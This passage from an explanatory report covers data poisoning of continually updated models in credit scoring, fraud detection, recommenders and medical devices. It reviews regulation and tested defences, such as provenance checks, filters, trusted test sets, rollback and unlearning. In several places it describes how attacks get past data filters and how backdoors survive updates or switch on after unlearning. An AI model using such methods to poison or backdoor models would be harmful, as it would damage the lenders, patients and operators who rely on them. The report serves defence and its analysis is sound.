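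The FDA is more specific in its guidance, which is not binding. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, named data poisoning as a threat and recommended that makers explain how they protect their models. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, reissued in February 2026, describes how makers can meet their security obligations. The PCCP guidance also contains only recommendations, and makers can choose whether to use a PCCP.

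Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act names data poisoning and requires high-risk systems to include measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. It also requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk of what it calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. A lender that gets no repayment data on the applicants it rejects has this kind of problem even without an attacker.

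These obligations don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as scoring people's credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices. The Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from the credit category, and an ordinary shop recommender is not on the high-risk list. Article 15 will therefore not cover either, though they are among the systems that outsiders can most easily feed false data.

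The Act also covers updates. After a "substantial modification", the provider needs a new conformity assessment to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes the provider defined in advance are exempt, much as they are under a PCCP, but that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A vague definition such as "retraining on new clinical data" would leave more room for poisoned data than one that named the hospitals supplying the data and limited how far the outputs could change.

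Banks face fewer rules written specifically for AI. US regulators' guidance on model risk, which dates back to 2011, advises banks to have models validated by people who did not develop them and to keep monitoring them in use. It isn't legally binding, although bank examiners may raise weaknesses they find. In the UK, a 2026 letter from the Bank of England to Parliament's Treasury Committee refers to the model risk principles the Bank published for banks in 2023. These principles also call for independent validation, but they set out what supervisors expect and are not themselves binding rules.

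The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The regulator proposed no new rules and expects firms to apply existing ones to AI, including those on the treatment of customers and the responsibility of senior managers. Some of the firms it examined had deployed AI tools before deciding who should deal with problems. In such a firm, an analyst who noticed suspicious training records might not know who could stop the next update.

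According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that it will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. This could produce better evidence about attacks. A bank that discovered poisoned records before retraining its fraud detector might have to report the attempt even though no customer had lost money. How much regulators learn will depend on what counts as significant and on whether firms check their data for poisoning.

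## How well defences have done in tests

A firm can defend against poisoning before training, during training, before it releases the new version, and after release. Researchers have tested defences at all four stages, but mostly on fixed datasets and rarely on systems in use.

### Checking the data before training

A provenance record shows where a training example came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners recommended that organisations verify provenance when they collect data and carry out quality controls, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

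There is little direct evidence that provenance checks work, because most attack experiments start with the poison already in the training data. How much the checks help probably depends on the attacker. Provenance records could have shown antivirus companies that many matching verdicts came from a single report. But they would not expose a criminal who makes odd purchases with their own card, because the records would be accurate.

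A firm that knows its sources can also limit how much each one contributes. Suppose one supplier provides 300 of the 1,000 records in an update batch, and all 300 are wrong by the same amount Δ. The batch average shifts by 0.3Δ. If the firm accepts at most 50 records per source, 750 remain and the shift falls to 50Δ/750, or about 0.07Δ. However, the firm would also discard 250 good records from an honest supplier of the same size. The limit fails if the attacker can register six accounts and send 50 records from each, so it should work better for hospitals and data suppliers, whose identity a firm can check, than for shoppers.

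Quality controls often include an outlier filter, which removes records that look unlike the rest. One common type measures the distance from each record to, say, its five nearest neighbours and drops the most isolated records. This can catch a single strange record but not six identical ones, because each of the six has the other five as neighbours at a distance of zero.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, developed three attacks that get past a broad range of filters meant to remove poisoned data. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that ignored the filters failed. Filters are therefore useful against careless attackers but protect much less against those who know how they work.

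*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) traces the weakness to the assumption that poisoned data lies far from clean data. This assumption was also false for the frauds in the Italian bank simulation. Pawlak and colleagues add that most standard filters are designed for cases where only a small part of the data is poisoned, whereas an attacker may control an entire update batch.

A newer filter held up better. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, looked for poison in the data used to fine-tune models that summarize text. They first trained a model on all the data, then estimated how much each training record i affected its error on a trusted example t:

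I = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

Here L is the model's error, ∇L its gradient, and H a matrix that describes how the error curves. If the gradients for i and t point in similar directions, training on i reduces the error on t. The filter picks out the records with the largest effects and checks them for reversed opinions, abusive language, factual errors and bias. Between 85% and 92% of the records it flagged were poisoned.

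Thota and Nilizadeh then removed the flagged records' effect from the model, which restored 85.3% of its original behaviour on average. Against attackers who adapted, for example by keeping each record's influence low, the defence restored 78% to 82%. This decline is much smaller than Koh's results would suggest, but Thota and Nilizadeh designed both the defence and the attacks. They also used small fine-tuning sets in which at least 2.5% of the records were poisoned. In a large dataset, each false record might have too little influence to stand out.

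### Training that discounts extreme records

Ordinary linear regression minimizes squared errors, so a record that is far from the others has a strong pull. Huber regression limits this pull. It counts an error e as

e²/2 if |e| ≤ δ, and δ(|e| − δ/2) if |e| > δ

In a Huber estimate, a record's influence stops growing once its distance from the estimate exceeds a threshold δ. Suppose a hospital estimates a typical weekly dose from 98 patients who need 30 mg and two false records of 100 mg. The ordinary average is 31.4 mg, while the Huber estimate with δ = 5 is 30.1 mg. If 40 of the 100 records were false, the average would be 58 mg and the Huber estimate about 33.3 mg. False doses of 40 mg would shift the Huber estimate just as much as doses of 100 mg, so the attacker doesn't need extreme values.

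Huber regression limits the influence of points far from the fitted line, which explains why poison hardly affected it in the warfarin experiment by Müller and colleagues. The approach is less reliable against attackers who try to stay inconspicuous, as in the Lending Club tests.

Defences that discount outliers need an honest majority. Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (2026) make this criticism of Krum, a rule for combining updates in federated learning, in *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*. If an attacker supplies most of a batch, the honest records become the outliers. Even without an attack, a detector that discounts outliers will be slower to learn a new kind of fraud, because the first examples also look extreme.

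An operator can also split the data among several models and use their majority vote. Suppose a bank trains 50 models on separate parts of its data, and 35 of them classify a payment as fraudulent. One false record can influence only one model, so an attacker needs at least ten false records, each in a different part, to produce a tie. The protection is easy to calculate, but each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data.

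Replay memory limited the damage in Pawlak's tests because its contents were certain to be clean. *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?* (Perla, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) found significant vulnerabilities in models with such memories, even when the attacker could see only the labels the model chose. A firm that relies on stored examples therefore has to check them.

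### Testing the new version before release

Firms commonly test a new version of a model on part of the latest data, which they keep out of training. If that data is poisoned, the worse model can score higher. Suppose a bank sets aside 10,000 recent payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, but 40 of the frauds went unnoticed and are labelled legitimate. A detector that flags only the other 60 gets a perfect score, while one that flags all 100 appears to have raised 40 false alarms.

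A better test uses trusted cases, whose labels the firm has checked independently, and enough of them to detect a small drop in accuracy. The backdoor in the ECG experiment lowered accuracy on clean recordings by only two percentage points. With 1,000 trusted recordings, the margin of error for each version's accuracy is about 2.2 points, so the firm could not be sure the new version was worse. With 10,000 recordings, the margin is about 0.7 points.

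Comparing the two versions case by case needs less data. Suppose they disagree on 40 of the 1,000 recordings, and the old version is right on 30 of those. If the versions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so the firm should investigate before releasing the update.

A trusted test set misses a backdoor if none of its cases contains the trigger. It also goes out of date as customers or patients change, and replacing it requires new labels that the firm can trust. A bank could get these labels by paying investigators to check a random sample of accepted payments every month, which would also uncover some of the fraud its detector missed.

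### A detector for poisoned batches

Pawlak and colleagues designed a detector for firms that have no old data to test on. It measures how much an update changes the inside of a network. The operator saves the old version, trains on the new batch, and runs that batch through both versions. At each layer of the network, the detector calculates the distance between the two versions' average outputs, then adds up these distances from the first layer to the last. If c₁ is the running total after the first of n layers and cₙ the total after the last, the detector computes the angle

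β = arctan((cₙ − c₁)/(n − 1))

A steep rise gives a large angle. To set the alarm threshold α, the operator trains several times on an early batch known to be clean, each time from different random starting conditions, and takes the largest angle. If a later update's angle β exceeds α, the operator restores the old version and skips the batch.

With this threshold, the detector caught 80% of the simple attacks, which distorted a whole batch, and 60% of the "bait" attacks, which distorted half of the classes in a batch. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% in the test with simple attacks and 86.2% in the test with bait attacks. Pawlak and colleagues describe the test set as 8% poisoned, but their detailed results fit 45 clean batches and 20 poisoned ones, which would make it about 31% poisoned. The detector wrongly flagged one of the 45 clean batches, or 2.2%.

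For a stream in which 8% of batches are poisoned, the numbers per 100 batches are therefore:

- simple attacks: 8 × 0.80 = 6.4 true alarms and 92 × 0.022 ≈ 2.0 false ones
- bait attacks: 8 × 0.60 = 4.8 true alarms and again about 2.0 false ones

About a quarter of the rejected batches would be clean in the first case and three tenths in the second. The overall accuracies come from a test with far more poison, so it would be wrong to apply them directly to a stream with 8% poison. Doing so would give 6.1 and 10.6 false alarms and imply that half to two thirds of the rejected batches were clean.

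The 2.2% estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one false alarm. The result is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 12%. The share of rejected batches that are clean also depends on how common attacks are. If one batch in 100 were poisoned by a simple attack, the detector would raise about 0.8 true alarms and 2.2 false alarms per 100 batches, so nearly three quarters of the batches it rejected would be clean.

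At this rate, a firm that updates its model every week would lose about one clean batch a year. When that happened, it would keep using the previous version for another week, which many firms could accept. A more sensitive threshold caught 95% of the simple attacks and 80% of the bait attacks, but it also flagged 20% of the clean batches, so the same firm would lose about ten clean batches a year.

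False alarms may harm a business more than expected from these averages. The clean test batches were all photographs from one collection, so none of them contained a sudden, legitimate change. If shopping habits shift suddenly, the first batch after the shift may change the model a lot and set off the alarm. The firm would then reject the batch and restore the old model. The next batch would look just as unusual, so the model would stay out of date when new data matters most. A firm that needs fresh data should have someone examine a flagged batch before discarding it.

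The tests used ordinary image distortions, so nobody has shown how well the detector works against an attacker who knows about it. The operator also has to be sure that the early batches are clean. Poisoning the first batch did by far the most damage in Pawlak's experiments, although a firm usually has more control over its starting data than over later deliveries. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification also evaluates an update by how it changes the model. Bose and colleagues' certificates can limit the harm from undetected attacks.

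### Rolling back and replaying clean data

If poisoned data gets through, the operator can restore a version of the model from before the attack and repeat the later training with clean data. Haider and colleagues used this as the reference method for repairing simulated controllers of electric-car chargers and solar panels. The attack lasted 50 training rounds of 25 steps each, so the repair required 1,250 steps. Retraining from scratch took 3,000 rounds, or 75,000 steps.

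The saving depends on how soon the operator finds the attack. If a bank that updates every week learns in September that a batch in March was poisoned, it has to replay about half a year of updates and check the later data for frauds the corrupted detector let through. A hospital that must delete old patient files may no longer have the data to replay.

Waiting for clean updates to repair the model takes less work but is risky. Guo and colleagues designed backdoors that survived later updates, and the backdoors in the Pythia tests faded only slowly.

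### Removing what the model has learned

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain records, using much less computation than retraining. Much of this research was motivated by privacy laws that let people ask companies to delete their data. The same methods could in principle remove the effects of poisoned records.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of them under generous conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing effort of the original training. None of them removed every kind of poison. This table gives the accuracy of a network on CIFAR-10, in per cent, after an attack meant to make it worse in general:

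| Treatment | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| More training on clean data | 87.7 | 86.7 |
| SCRUB | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| More training of the last layers only | 71.2 | 63.8 |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9 | 43.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2 | 89.2 |

SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on clean records and differ from them on poisoned ones. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the parameters to increase the error on the poisoned records. Here it left the network no more accurate than guessing. Three of the five methods in the table did more harm than leaving the poison in place.

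More training on clean data repaired most of the general damage but typically failed against targeted attacks. The model's overall accuracy stayed high despite these attacks, so a firm that checked only accuracy could wrongly conclude that the attack was over.

The difference makes sense if poison changes a part of the model that clean data never uses. Suppose a fraud score contains a term w · x, where x is 1 for payments with an attacker's chosen combination of features and 0 for all others. A training step changes w in proportion to x, which is 0 for every clean payment, so no amount of clean data will change w. In a linear regression experiment, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the correction the model needed lay almost at right angles to the direction in which clean data pushed it. In another test, they found that poison had moved the model much further than random clean records had,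 so undoing its effect would take more steps. They tested these explanations only on simple models, so other causes may matter in deep networks.

Unlearning is also difficult to verify. A firm might run an ordinary membership inference attack afterwards and find no trace of the deleted records. In a more sensitive test, Pawelczyk and colleagues added faint random noise to some training images, kept a copy of the noise, and checked whether the model's behaviour was still correlated with it after unlearning. Most methods passed the ordinary test, but none fully passed this one.

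*Position* (2026), which criticizes how loosely researchers use the term "machine unlearning", still treats Pawelczyk's conclusion as valid. Thota and Nilizadeh got more encouraging results. Their filter, combined with gradient ascent, needed between a sixth and a quarter of the resources of full retraining and hardly reduced the quality of the summaries. This doesn't refute Pawelczyk's conclusion, because they used different models and their poison changed summaries in general, without a trigger. Gradient ascent can therefore work well on one task and ruin a model on another. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, also found that success varied considerably with the attack, even when the operator knew which records were poisoned.

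*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) examines another weakness of gradient ascent. The method lowers the score of the attacker's chosen class and raises the scores of all the others, so the trigger may produce a different wrong answer. A fraud detector has only two classes, so if the trigger used to make it accept a payment, unlearning could make it decline every payment with the trigger's features, including honest ones. A bank that tested only whether the original attack still worked would miss this.

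Chapagain and colleagues train the model to give the same answer whether or not the trigger is present. They report better results than existing methods but offer no formal guarantee. The operator has to know or reconstruct the trigger, which is hard if it is an unusual combination of ordinary payment details.

*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to repair a poisoned model without the original training data or a list of the poisoned records. The method uses a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption to estimate how the poison changed the model's parameters, then subtracts that change. In tests, it nearly eliminated backdoors and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. It could suit a clinic that has deleted its old records, if someone can identify the type of poison.

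Firms will often find only some of the poisoned data. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing unlearning methods get rapidly worse when the operator has identified less than 80% of the corrupted data. Even full retraining may then fail, because the remaining poisoned data goes back into the model. In *Potion* (2024), Schoepf and Foster designed a method for this situation that reduced the average accuracy lost through unlearning from 5.68% to 1.41%. These findings are a strong argument for CISA's advice on provenance, because a firm that knows which supplier sent one poisoned record can remove everything else from that supplier as well.

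Attackers can also exploit the removal process. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays inactive until the operator unlearns certain camouflage records, so a deletion request could activate it. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes poison that makes low-compute deletion so inaccurate that the operator has to retrain the model. A firm should therefore repeat its release tests after every deletion.

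### Locking the model

Locking a model is the only complete defence against poisoning through new data, but the protection lasts only until the maker trains the next version. A locked model also gets steadily worse if there is concept drift.

Let c be the amount by which a model's weekly losses grow for each week since its last update. If a firm updates every T weeks, drift costs it cT/2 per week on average. Suppose also that each update has a probability p of letting in poison that costs L. The expected cost per week is then

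cT/2 + pL/T

This is lowest when T = √(2pL/c). For a fraud detector with c = €1,000, p = 1% and L = €200,000, the best interval is two weeks. For a medical dosing model with slow drift and severe possible harm, c might be €100, p 0.1% and L €20 million, which gives 20 weeks. These figures are invented, but they show why a hospital and a bank could reasonably choose different intervals.

In the formula, the risk depends on the number of updates. That fits an intruder who occasionally gets into a database just before training, but not a seller who sends fake clicks every day, because a quarterly update trains on thirteen weeks of them. If the risk per update grows in proportion to the time between updates, poisoning causes the same loss per week however rarely the firm updates, and waiting only adds losses from drift. Locking then helps only if the firm uses the time to inspect the data.

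Experiments with poisoned data rarely measure drift, so a firm can't use them to decide how often to update its model. A firm can measure its own losses from drift by keeping a copy of January's model, running it on each later month's cases and comparing its errors with those of the updated versions. The probability of an attack is much harder to estimate.

Locking a model makes most sense where drift is slow, one mistake can injure someone, and the maker has few trusted cases for testing updates. This is true of much diagnostic software. Locking is a poor choice for fraud detection, because criminals who find a kind of payment that gets through can repeat it until the next release. Recommenders also need new data to learn about new products. For both, the tests support frequent updates with a trusted test set, saved versions and a person who can stop a release.

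A glucose monitor's sensor ages, so a locked calibration would become inaccurate within the sensor's life. The maker can lock all the software except the calibration, and limit how far the calibration can move in total from the factory setting.
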